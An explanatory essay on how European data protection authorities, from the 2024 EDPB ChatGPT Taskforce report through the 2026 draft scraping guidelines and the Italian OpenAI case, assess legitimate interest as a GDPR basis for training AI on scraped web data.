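# The EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce report on web scraping and legitimate interest as a basis for AI training

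## What the taskforce was and what its report says about scraped data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which Europe's national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its interim *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, published in May 2024, deals in part with web scraping, the automated extraction and storage of information from publicly available web pages. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had trained its models on text from the web, much of it about identifiable people, without asking those people for permission. It argued that it did not need permission because the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data without consent where it has a "legitimate interest" that the interests of the people affected do not override. The taskforce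 set out how the authorities would test that argument.

### Why the authorities needed a taskforce

A company established in the EU deals mainly with one national authority on cross-border processing, that of the country where it has its main establishment. This arrangement is called the one-stop-shop, and the authority in charge is the lead authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment until 15 February 2024. From then on, its Irish company gave it access to the one-stop-shop, with the Irish authority in the lead, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Before that date, any national authority could investigate OpenAI independently, but none could act for the others.

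Italy's authority acted first, temporarily banning ChatGPT in spring 2023. It let the service return after OpenAI made changes, including adding a form for requesting the removal of personal data. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024), a bulletin by English barristers, describes these events and adds that the Italian investigation continued after the service returned. On 13 April 2023 the members of the EDPB discussed the Italian action and set up the taskforce. Its initial purpose, according to the statement reproduced in Finextra's *ChatGPT's AI privacy concerns the subject of new EU taskforce*, was "to foster cooperation and to exchange information" on possible enforcement.

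On 16 January 2024 the members specified the taskforce's mandate and decided to publish interim results. The EDPB asked the taskforce to exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI, help them coordinate what they told the public, and quickly list issues that needed a common approach. The mandate did not allow the taskforce to decide cases. The national authorities continued to run the investigations, using their own powers to demand information from OpenAI and to audit it.

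The taskforce gave the authorities a common questionnaire, which several of them sent to OpenAI. It covers the legal basis for processing, data security, retention periods and the rights of the people concerned, among other things. The questionnaire is five pages long and is annexed to the taskforce report. The Irish law firm Philip Lee considers it a useful guide to what a regulator might ask any developer of a large language model. The report covers only the period from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to February 2024, as another Irish firm, William Fry, notes in *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024).

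### The legal terms

The taskforce wrote for specialists and assumed they knew the basic concepts of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) provide recent official wording for these concepts. The guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB opened a public consultation in July 2026.

Personal data include any information that identifies a person directly, such as a name, a picture or contact details, or indirectly, because others could link it to that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A forum post without a name can therefore be personal data if its details identify its author. The data subject is the person the data concern. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing. The national authorities opened their investigations against OpenAI as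 a controller.

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, from extracting and cleaning them to storing them. Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists the available bases. Consent is one, but the EDPB thinks it would most probably not work for scraping, since a scraper has no relationship with the people on the pages it copies and usually cannot identify them all, let alone ask them. That leaves private developers, for the most part, with legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). It has three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them:

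- The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest.
- The processing is necessary for that interest.
- The interests and fundamental rights of the data subjects do not override it. Checking this is called the balancing test.

Article 9 prohibits the processing of special categories of data, such as data on health, political opinion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. To process such data, a developer needs both a legal basis and an exception. A developer that passes the balancing test could still break the law by storing one person's medical history without an exception.

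### Legitimate interest and the safeguards

The taskforce began its analysis of lawfulness from this double requirement: a condition from Article 6(1) for each processing and, where applicable, an exception from Article 9(2) as well, as Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* recounts. It then divided the work of building and running ChatGPT into five stages:

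1. collection of training data, by web scraping or by reuse of existing datasets
2. pre-processing of the data, including filtering
3. training
4. prompts and ChatGPT's output
5. training ChatGPT with prompts

The division matters because the data subject's position changes between stages. Someone who types a prompt can read OpenAI's terms first, while someone whose name appears on a scraped page may never have heard of the company. The taskforce examined collection, pre-processing and training together because all three handle scraped material and share its particular risks. Software gathers information about many aspects of people's lives from many public sources, and this may include special categories of data. Because the stages are examined together, a filter that OpenAI applies during pre-processing can count in favour of the earlier collection in the same balancing test.

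OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f), as the legal basis for its scraping. Philip Lee points out that Meta did the same for its Llama models a few weeks after the report appeared, and that the privacy policies of Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI also cited legitimate interest. The authorities' view of OpenAI's argument was therefore likely to matter for most of the industry.

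The taskforce listed the three conditions of legitimate interest but gave them very unequal attention. On necessity, it said little beyond the general rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Seven months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) split necessity into whether the processing will in fact serve the interest and whether a less intrusive way of serving it exists. The taskforce considered neither question for ChatGPT. It did not ask, for instance, whether OpenAI could have trained a comparable model on a smaller or more selective part of the web. This gap in the reasoning matters because the conditions are cumulative, so unnecessary processing is unlawful under Article 6(1)(f) however well the controller protects the data. A developer that copies text from very large numbers of sites can expect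 the objection that less data would have been enough.

The taskforce wrote mostly about the balancing test. It called for a careful weighing of OpenAI's interest against the rights of data subjects, taking into account people's reasonable expectations, meaning what they could fairly foresee being done with their data. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, a law firm's digest, lists these expectations and the controller's safeguards as the two factors that the authorities stressed. The taskforce gave details only about the safeguards. It did not say what a person who posted in a web forum in 2012 could have foreseen about language models, or whether expectations change once scraping for AI has become common knowledge.

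Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that reduce the effect of processing on data subjects. Two hypothetical developers might have the same commercial interest but collect data differently. One copies every page its software can reach and trains on the result. The other leaves out people-search sites and social media profiles, and strips names and telephone numbers from what remains. The second developer has a stronger case when its interest is balanced against the impact on data subjects, because that impact is much smaller. The taskforce likewise considered that adequate safeguards could reduce the undue impact on data subjects and so tip the balance in the controller's favour.

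Paragraph 17 of the report, which 5 Essex Chambers quote at length, contains the examples. OpenAI could define "precise collection criteria" so that its software collects only certain material. It could also avoid collecting certain categories of data, or exclude entire sources, such as public social media profiles. Anyone can read a public profile, so the taskforce did not treat public access as settling whether a developer should copy a page.

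The paragraph then uses firmer wording for deleting or anonymising scraped personal data "before the training stage". Safeguards *could* include collection criteria and exclusions, but measures to delete or anonymise the data *should* be in place. William Fry's summary of the passage places these measures both before and after training, but the quoted sentence mentions only before. The timing matters in practice because a developer can delete a line from a dataset far more easily than it can remove what a finished model has learned from that line.

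Read strictly, this last safeguard would require OpenAI to delete or anonymise all personal data before training, so it would need a legal basis only for collecting and cleaning the data. The taskforce is very unlikely to have expected this, since ChatGPT answers questions about politicians and musicians. The taskforce may have meant only that developers should remove what they can, but the report does not state how much they must remove.

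The taskforce concluded that the burden of proving such measures effective "lies with OpenAI", according to the news site DailyAI, which quotes the report. This follows from the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. OpenAI therefore has to show that a filter works, and stating that one exists would not be enough. An authority does not have to show that the filter let personal data through. The taskforce named no test, error rate or form of documentation that would count as proof.

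### Special categories of data

Scraped text also contains special categories of data, and a favourable balance of interests is not enough to justify processing them. The taskforce considered one exception to the prohibition, Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". This exception seems at first to fit web scraping, which collects only data already on public pages.

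The taskforce wrote that data being publicly accessible does not mean the data subject has manifestly made them public. A controller that wants to use the exception has to ascertain whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A blogger who writes openly about living with diabetes probably meets the standard. A patient whose illness a newspaper revealed does not, and neither does someone whose religion a cousin mentioned in a comment under a photograph, because neither published the information themselves. A scraper collects the same kind of text in each case. The exception is limited even for famous people, since much of what the public knows about their health or beliefs comes from journalists, as the data protection lawyers Moerel and Storm observe in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*.

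To apply the exception properly, someone would have to look at each item and judge one person's intention. The taskforce acknowledged that such a case-by-case examination is hardly possible with the large amounts of data involved in web scraping. It went back to the safeguards, and said that these should include filtering out the special categories of data. It could have concluded instead that developers cannot use the exception at scale and that scraping such data is unlawful unless another exception applies.

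The taskforce named two points for the filtering. During collection, the developer chooses its criteria to avoid taking in such data. Immediately afterwards, before any training starts, the developer deletes whatever got through. Moerel and Storm regard this as the strictest part of the report.

In the balancing test, a better filter means a smaller impact, and at some point the controller's interest prevails. Article 9, however, prohibits any processing of special categories of data unless an exception applies, so a developer whose filter catches 99 per cent of such data still needs an exception for the remaining one per cent. If the developer filters after collection, it has already processed the data it deletes, because collection is itself processing. The taskforce did not say which rule would permit the processing that filters fail to prevent. The EDPB addressed this question only in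 its 2026 draft, drawing on a court judgment about search engines.

### Informing the people concerned

Scraping also makes it hard to meet the duty to tell people what happens to their data. When a controller obtains personal data from a source other than the data subject, Article 14 requires it to tell that person the purposes of the processing, its legal basis and the source of the data, among other things. A company that scrapes the web would have to do this for millions of people, many of whom it has no contact details for.

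Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform people individually where doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The taskforce recognised this difficulty and said the exception could apply to web scraping if all its requirements are met, according to the law firm activeMind.legal. A controller that relies on the exception must still take appropriate measures to protect data subjects. The EDPB says these must always include making the information publicly available, for example in a notice on the controller's website.

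This concession helps developers, but it also makes the balancing test somewhat harder for them to pass. People who have never had reason to look for a notice on OpenAI's website will neither expect the processing nor object to it. The taskforce had made reasonable expectations a factor in the balance, but it did not connect the two points. It was more demanding about prompts. According to activeMind.legal, whether OpenAI tells its users clearly enough that it may train on what they type will weigh heavily in the assessment of that processing.

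### What the taskforce left undecided

The taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful. Investigations were still running in several countries, and the taskforce wrote that it was "not yet possible to provide a full description of the results". It called its conclusions preliminary views. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), these views do not prejudge the analysis that each authority will make in its own investigation.

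The taskforce reached a negative view on accuracy but no comparable conclusion, for or against, on legitimate interest as a basis for scraping. It found that OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading ChatGPT's output, but that "they are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", a sentence Reuters put near the top of its news story. On legitimate interest, the taskforce only listed measures that might help and stated who must prove that they do.

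Several lawyers nevertheless took the report as good news for developers. Philip Lee found it perhaps more accepting than many had expected. 5 Essex Chambers thought the EDPB was creating a route, if only a preliminary one, for AI companies to operate within the GDPR, when it might have declared that scraping has no adequate legal basis. That is a fair reading of the report's direction, but the report does not give companies permission to scrape. A company that adopted every safeguard in paragraph 17 would still have to show necessity and would need an exception for any special categories of data it collected despite the safeguards. An authority could also disagree with how the company balanced the interests involved.

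That last possibility was realistic. Reuters reported that the findings were a "common denominator" among the national authorities, meaning the part they could agree on. The findings do not bind any of those authorities. The Dutch authority, a member of the same board, had issued its own guidance at about that time. Moerel and Storm point out that the Dutch authority took the position there that web scraping is almost always unlawful.

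## How data protection authorities have developed the test since 2024

The Dutch authority's position was hard to reconcile with a taskforce report that listed ways to make scraping lawful. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, giving as one reason that the national authorities had "no harmonised position". The EDPB has since addressed legitimate interest in Opinion 28/2024 and in its draft guidelines of July 2026. Both documents say that developers may use this legal basis, but that each developer must justify it for its own model and data.

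Authorities have good reason to assess legitimate interest case by case. Requiring consent would in effect prohibit large-scale scraping, while treating public data as free for any use would leave little protection for a person whose address or illness appeared on someone else's page. A case-by-case test lets an authority treat a carefully filtered text model differently from a voice-cloning tool whose maker used any recording it could find. It also makes the developer, who chose the sources and can change them, responsible for justifying their use. The drawback is that a developer cannot be sure its assessment was good enough until an authority has examined it.

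In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB told the national authorities how to assess a developer's claim of legitimate interest. They should check how much personal data the developer uses, and treat the use as unnecessary if a model without personal data would serve the same purpose. They should not assume that people expect the training merely because a privacy policy mentions it. A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test may add safeguards, such as a waiting period between collection and training in which people can object. The EDPB also said that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, so that nobody is likely to extract personal data from it, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use.

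The 2026 draft guidelines apply the test specifically to scraping. They cover private organisations that scrape outside sources for generative AI or reuse a dataset that someone else scraped, but not a company's use of data it already holds. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still had only version 1.0. According to the IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, major structural changes are unlikely, but small and important clarifications could follow.

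### Why consent is all but ruled out

A developer that scrapes web pages cannot ask everyone who appears on them for consent, and some of those people do not know that information about them is online. According to the EDPB, publishing on an open web page does not mean agreeing that a developer may scrape it for a specific purpose. The EDPB also says that developers cannot infer consent from the absence of robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone.

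Since the EDPB sees little room for relying on the other legal bases, a developer that fails the legitimate interest test will usually have no alternative.

Legitimate interest gives people some control through the right to object in Article 21. A person may object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The developer must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. This right is weaker than consent because it helps only people who know about the scraping. It also works badly after training, when the data are hard to remove.

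### Interest and necessity

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real, not speculative. A company building a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud can easily describe its interest, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not yet know how customers will use it. In that case, the EDPB recommends stating whether the objective of the development is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. A statement that the company is building a general-purpose model for sale would seem to be enough.

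This low threshold makes necessity harder to test, because it is harder for an authority to call any particular data unnecessary when the purpose is vague. A company that builds a general-purpose model can find a use for almost any text, including recipe blogs that would have no obvious use in building a fraud detector.

The taskforce had said almost nothing about necessity. The EDPB now asks whether there is "an equally effective and less intrusive way" to reach the developer's goal. It suggests, for example, narrowing the collection criteria, which it thinks may be crucial. Developers could also use synthetic data (artificially generated records) in place of real data, or pseudonymise the data, for example by replacing names with placeholders. The EDPB contrasts targeted scraping, such as collecting pages in one language or on one topic, with a crawler that follows every link it discovers.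 The operator of such a crawler may know little about the personal data it is gathering.

The EDPB gives more practical detail under data minimisation, the principle that a controller may process only the personal data it needs. Before collection, the developer should:

- consider synthetic data, define precise criteria and map the data it expects to find
- filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations
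- skip sites that structurally contain such data or data about vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by minors
- skip sites that clearly oppose scraping, through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a task meant to keep automated visitors out

During collection, the controller should filter out data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Where feasible, it should then anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. The EDPB adds that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data.

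A developer can argue that a model trained on a small part of the web performs worse, so the smaller dataset is not an "equally effective" alternative. The EDPB offers no method for checking this claim, but it quotes a stricter standard in a footnote to Opinion 28/2024. Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an Advocate General (an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice), considered whether German immigration authorities needed a central register of EU citizens. He wrote that for an alternative system, "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". By that standard, a developer might have to accept a somewhat weaker model if it could train it on much less personal data. The EDPB did not adopt the standard in its own text, which refers to alternatives that work "just as effectively".

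### What goes into the balance

The EDPB begins with data subjects' interest in controlling their own data. It adds that indiscriminate scraping may make people feel watched and censor themselves, partly because a model connected to a web search tool might help to identify someone who meant to write anonymously. Deepfakes are another risk. The impact weighs more heavily if the data reveal someone's location or finances, or concern children.

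The EDPB says much less about the developer's side. In Opinion 28/2024 it accepted that benefits to data subjects, such as easier access to information or education, may count. It did not explain how an authority should weigh a useful product against a small loss of privacy for millions of people.

The taskforce had left open what people who post online could foresee. The EDPB has since said that they may now be aware that others collect and reuse what they publish, but cannot be assumed to expect this in all situations, for all purposes and for all types of data. The developer has to consider the kind of website, any restrictions on scraping, and whether the person is, for instance, a minor or a public figure. People are generally more likely to expect reuse of what they themselves made visible to everyone.

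The EDPB does not settle how to judge a person's expectations about an old forum post. Recital 47 of the GDPR, which the EDPB quotes in Opinion 28/2024, refers to what a person can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". A scraper collects a post when it copies the page, perhaps many years after the author wrote the post. On a literal reading, an authority would judge a 2012 post copied in 2026 by the expectations of 2026. This would favour developers, even where the author has long forgotten the post.

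### The EDPB's four examples

Two of the EDPB's examples concern a person who uploads material to a content-sharing platform. In example 4, the platform is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The EDPB concludes that these users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their data. In example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect such scraping. The same person could upload the same material in both cases, so the result depends on the platform's policy, over which an ordinary user has little influence. Many sites neither prohibit scraping nor warn users about it, and the EDPB gives no example for them.

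Expectations are only one factor in the balancing test, so neither of these examples settles whether the scraping is lawful. The EDPB goes further in examples 6 and 7. In example 6, an organisation collects numerous publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

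Example 7 concerns an organisation that builds a text model using only freely accessible content that the data subjects have manifestly made public. It leaves out copyright-protected content whose owners have objected to text and data mining. It takes steps against memorisation, in which a model retains training text and can later reproduce it, and it restricts problematic output. It also helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. In this case, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

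The safeguards explain most of the difference between the results in examples 6 and 7. Public access cannot explain it, because the recordings in example 6 are as public as the text in example 7. The product probably matters too, since a copy of someone's voice can easily be used to impersonate them.

Few developers of large models could use Example 7 as a template. It covers only content that was manifestly made public by the people it concerns, and the taskforce had recognised that nobody can check this item by item at this scale. A developer that copied news reports or complaints about named doctors would fall outside the example even if it adopted every other measure. Developers would also have to show necessity, because the example concerns only the balancing test.

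### Which safeguards count

The taskforce let almost any protective measure count in the developer's favour. In paragraph 65 of its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB counts only measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so developers lose much of the credit they could have claimed under the taskforce report. The draft guidelines now list precise collection criteria and the exclusion of certain data or sources under data minimisation, as steps a controller should take anyway.

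The EDPB's treatment of robots.txt has changed in the same way. Opinion 28/2024 listed respect for robots.txt among the possible safeguards for scraping, unless necessity already required it. The draft treats it as part of data minimisation, and a developer that ignores robots.txt also weakens its argument about reasonable expectations. *Caught in the web* (2026), a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the draft as largely consistent with earlier EDPB positions, which is true of the test as a whole but less so of robots.txt.

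The EDPB does not keep to its own distinction. Its list of additional safeguards in paragraph 66 includes excluding certain data categories and sources, which it calls important for data minimisation as well as for limiting the impact on people. The list also includes deleting unnecessary personal data as soon as possible, although a controller has no right to keep such data anyway.

One way to make sense of this is to treat the same kind of measure as a duty up to a point and as a safeguard beyond it. A developer that deletes telephone numbers its model does not need is only complying with the law. A developer that leaves out a useful forum because its members discuss domestic abuse gives something up, and that can count in the balance. The EDPB supports this reading in Opinion 28/2024, where it says that measures on its list may count when no specific GDPR obligation requires them. Some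 measures qualify more clearly:

- a right to object before scraping begins, at the person's discretion
- an opt-out list for particular websites
- an updated public list of the sites scraped
- technical steps against memorisation

The EDPB has changed the taskforce's suggestion that developers exclude public social media profiles. It now suggests excluding personal data that visitors can see only after logging in, as well as freely accessible data where people cannot reasonably be aware of the access, for instance because a scraper receives more information from a social network than an ordinary user does. The suggested exclusions do not cover profiles that anyone can open without an account, unless the network is used mainly by minors or opposes scraping. In an example about the duty to inform, the EDPB describes a developer that collects social media pages without direct identifiers, and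 it does not object to the source. The list of exclusions is not exhaustive, so an authority could still ask a developer to leave public profiles out.

### The Italian decision against OpenAI

Italy's authority, the Garante, completed its investigation of OpenAI shortly before the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which became public that December, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The violations included an unreported data breach, poor transparency and the lack of age checks.

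The Garante examined only whether OpenAI could prove that it had identified a legal basis before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used the launch date because OpenAI offered the service to people in the EU from that day. OpenAI began work on its legitimate interest assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. It argued that the GDPR became applicable only once people in the EU had discovered the service. The Garante replied that the GDPR's application depends on the company's intention to offer a service, regardless of when users discover it, and held that the assessment came too late.

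The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training. It considered this a question about a continuing violation, which was the Irish authority's responsibility, and sent the file there. It therefore never weighed OpenAI's safeguards in the balancing test, although the company had described several, such as excluding websites with large volumes of personal data. OpenAI also said it had collected the pre-training data before the service was available in the EU. Under the starting date the Garante used, the GDPR did not yet apply to OpenAI at that time.

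The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lost its competence when OpenAI's Irish company gained recognition as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date and had to hand over only continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Relying on an EDPB opinion from 2019, she held that a case still pending when a company acquires its main or only EU establishment must go to the new lead authority. She treated OpenAI's nine other grounds, including the one on legal basis, as "absorbed", meaning she did not need to rule on them.

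The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, described the fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe and the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the full grounds became available only on 28 May. They do not support the second description, because the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The Garante has "temporarily removed" the decision from its website.

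### Supervision by the Irish authority

The judgment confirms that much depends on the Irish Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for OpenAI and many other American technology companies. In April 2026, one of its commissioners said the Commission can review whether AI model providers apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

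Much of the Data Protection Commission's work on AI takes place outside formal inquiries. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes its supervision as a voluntary model that allows it to influence a product's design before processing starts. The authority dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025. The web summary, *DPC AI Insights Report*, names legitimate interest for AI training as a critical area of focus. The authority reports significant improvements in companies' legal bases, transparency and data minimisation, and says most of its AI engagements ended in recommendations. A recommendation can improve a product before launch, but it is not a finding that the training is lawful, and it gives other developers less guidance than a reasoned public decision would.

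Ireland's DPC is strict about timing, as the Garante was. It has told companies that transparency after processing cannot make up for a failure to inform people beforehand (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Transparency issues arose in 72 per cent of its supervision function's decisions.

According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, the Data Protection Commission required LinkedIn to provide more detailed risk assessments, including its legitimate interest assessment, for its plan to train AI on members' data. Within five months of starting the training, LinkedIn must also report on whether its safeguards work, and its users should have received notices explaining how to object. *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that both LinkedIn and Meta had to introduce data minimisation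 measures and protections for under-18s. However, these companies were training on their own users' data and could notify them directly, which a scraper usually cannot do.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has refused to allow at least one kind of AI training, which uses data that AI agents extract from users' private messages. Several companies had planned to train models this way. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, the Commission called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and said that the companies had committed not to do it. One of its concerns was that people who write to someone with such an agent are unlikely to know that it may read their messages. The Commission suggested no safeguards that would make this training acceptable.

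## The views that the test is too lenient or too strict

Apart from the Irish refusal, data protection authorities have mostly told AI developers how they might qualify for legitimate interest. Some privacy organisations criticise this approach because they think scraped training data can hardly ever meet the conditions and that the authorities should admit it. Developers and their suppliers want firmer permission, which the EU's legislators are now considering.

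### The case against nearly all scraping

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington took the most sweeping position on the EDPB's draft guidelines. In comments submitted on 30 October 2026, the day the consultation closed, it urged the EDPB to state more firmly when developers cannot lawfully scrape the web for AI training, "which is nearly always".

The EDPB's reasoning gives this view some support, since few developers of large models could follow its one favourable example. If hardly any developer can pass the test, guidance on how to pass may lead companies to believe mistakenly that they have passed.

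However, Article 6(1)(f) requires a case-by-case assessment of processing. The EDPB can interpret the GDPR but cannot withdraw a legal basis that the legislature gave to private controllers in general. EPIC's "nearly always" is best read as a prediction that most developers would fail the test, and there is little evidence to check it against. In OpenAI's case, the Italian authority never reached the balancing test.

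EPIC objects that the draft guidelines leave out scrapers whose datasets were not explicitly meant for AI training at the outset. Data brokers often build huge datasets by scraping and sell them for several purposes, so they would escape the EDPB's recommendations on what to do before scraping, such as defining the scope of the data and assessing the risks. For instance, a broker might scrape professional profiles for recruiters and sell the same file to an AI developer two years later.

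EPIC has found a gap in the guidance, but the GDPR itself still applies to that broker. The draft guidelines do cover the developer that buys the file, but by then the data has already been collected. The developer can filter it but cannot go back and choose the sources more carefully.

Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI and privacy, criticised the taskforce in 2024 for accepting legitimate interest without explaining how OpenAI could meet its conditions. The criticism was fair, especially on necessity, even though the taskforce had no power to decide the case. The EDPB has since only partly answered it.

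### The Dutch authority and commercial interests

In its guidance of May 2024, the Dutch data protection authority took the view that a purely commercial interest cannot be legitimate. Because data protection is a fundamental right, on this view a company may limit it without consent only for an interest that the law itself protects, and making money is not such an interest. Most cases would then have ended at the first condition, and a commercial scraper would have failed however good its safeguards were, because safeguards are weighed only later in the test.

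The EU's Court of Justice rejected this view on 4 October 2024, in case C-621/22. The Dutch tennis association had sold its members' data without their consent to two sponsors, a sports goods seller and a gambling provider. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association, which challenged the fine, and the Dutch court asked the Court of Justice whether a commercial interest could count as legitimate. The Court answered that it could, as long as the interest is lawful, even if no statute provides for it.

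The judgment removes the Dutch authority's simplest argument against AI developers, but it does not make commercial scraping lawful. The Court was strict about the other two conditions. On necessity, it noted that the association could have told its members in advance and asked whether they agreed. On the balance of interests, it asked whether members could have expected the association to sell their data, and noted that contact with a gambling company might harm some of them. It left the final assessment to the Dutch court.

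An AI developer could argue that scrapers cannot use this less intrusive method. A critic could answer that a tennis club at least knows its members, and that a company with no connection to the people concerned should not be held to a lower standard than the club. The judgment does not settle this. The Dutch authority can still maintain that scraping is almost always unlawful, but it now has to show this case by case under the necessity and balancing tests.

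### People who never dealt with an AI company

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, led by the campaigner Max Schrems, objects that companies could use the data of people who have never been their customers, including things those people typed into chats or social media decades ago (*AI*, statement of 23 October 2026). noyb was criticising a proposed change to the GDPR, but the objection applies equally to scraping under the present law.

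Recital 47 of the GDPR supports noyb's position because it ties a person's reasonable expectations to their relationship with the controller, and a scraper usually has no relationship with the people whose data it collects.

In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine could in principle rely on legitimate interest to process data about people it had no dealings with, and gave those people a right to have certain results removed. AI developers can argue for the same treatment. The comparison is weaker for removal, since a search engine can drop a link much more easily than a developer can remove a fact from a trained model.

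### The developers' case

On a help page about how it develops its models, OpenAI defends its reliance on legitimate interest. It argues that language models help people write, program, learn and do research, and that these benefits require a large amount of training information. It adds that it does not mean to harm individuals and that its main sources are already public. Meta made a similar argument about Europe in June 2024, when it said that models trained without Europeans' public posts would not properly understand Europe's languages and cultures.

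These arguments address different conditions of the test. The benefits give the interest more weight, and the EDPB accepts that benefits to data subjects may count in the balance. Public availability is a weaker argument for the companies, because the taskforce and the EDPB both declined to treat it as permission. The claim about quantity shows that a model needs a lot of text, but to establish necessity a developer would also have to explain why the text must include so many identifiable people. Meta's point about languages is stronger in this respect, at least for small languages with little text to choose from, although a model can learn a language such as Estonian without learning who wrote each sentence.

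Companies also complain of uncertainty. When EU governments were considering dropping a clause on AI from the GDPR reform, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* argued that removing it could undo some of the legal clarity the EDPB's guidance had helped create. It also pointed out that the guidance is not binding. A company may therefore follow it closely and still lose in court.

### Robots.txt as a sign of what people want

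Zyte sells web scraping services, so it stands to lose if more websites become off limits. In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, its legal chief, Sally-Anne Hinfey, argues that the EDPB gives too much weight to robots.txt and CAPTCHA. She says that website operators use these tools to manage automated traffic and block attacks, that the tools cannot distinguish personal data from the rest of a page, and that robots.txt covers how crawlers behave on a site but not what happens to the content afterwards.

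Hinfey's main point is that platforms usually choose these settings, because few people run their own website. Someone may post on a social network specifically to reach everyone, and the platform may then block AI crawlers without asking them. Treating the platform's setting as the person's wish attributes to them a choice they never made. Zyte also warns of "accidental monopolies". This is plausible, because a large platform could shut out other developers while still training on its own users' posts, a practice that the draft guidelines do not cover.

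The EDPB has a good answer on the balancing test. Reasonable expectations concern what people can foresee, which may differ from what they want. If a platform tells its users that it does not allow AI development with their data, as in the EDPB's example 5, those users can fairly expect developers not to use it, whoever made the decision.

Zyte's objection is harder to answer where the EDPB asks developers, for the sake of data minimisation, to skip sites that oppose scraping. A developer who follows robots.txt might skip a catalogue of machine parts but scrape a forum containing hundreds of medical histories, because only the catalogue's site disallows scraping. The rule is therefore an unreliable way to collect less personal data, though it may still be a sensible way to respect website operators.

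### The Commission's Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding AI provisions to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposed Article 88c, as reproduced in SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, processing that is necessary for the controller's interests in developing or operating an AI system or model "may be pursued for legitimate interests". The article adds the qualifier "where appropriate" and an exception for cases where other EU or national laws explicitly require otherwise.

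*Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, concluded that the proposed Article 88c would help a developer only with the first condition, the existence of a legitimate interest. The developer would still have to prove necessity and a favourable balance of interests on the facts of its own case. Since the EDPB already accepts almost any lawful and clearly described interest, Article 88c would mostly have confirmed what developers could already assume.

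For people who simply do not want to be in a training set, the Commission's proposal would have been better than current law in one respect. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) describes an unconditional right to object to their data being used this way, whereas the existing right in Article 21 is conditional.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. They supported Article 88c provided there were safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). They were far more critical of the package's proposed change to the definition of personal data, which the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said "would significantly narrow the concept". White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the opinion supported the governments that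 wanted to keep the existing definition.

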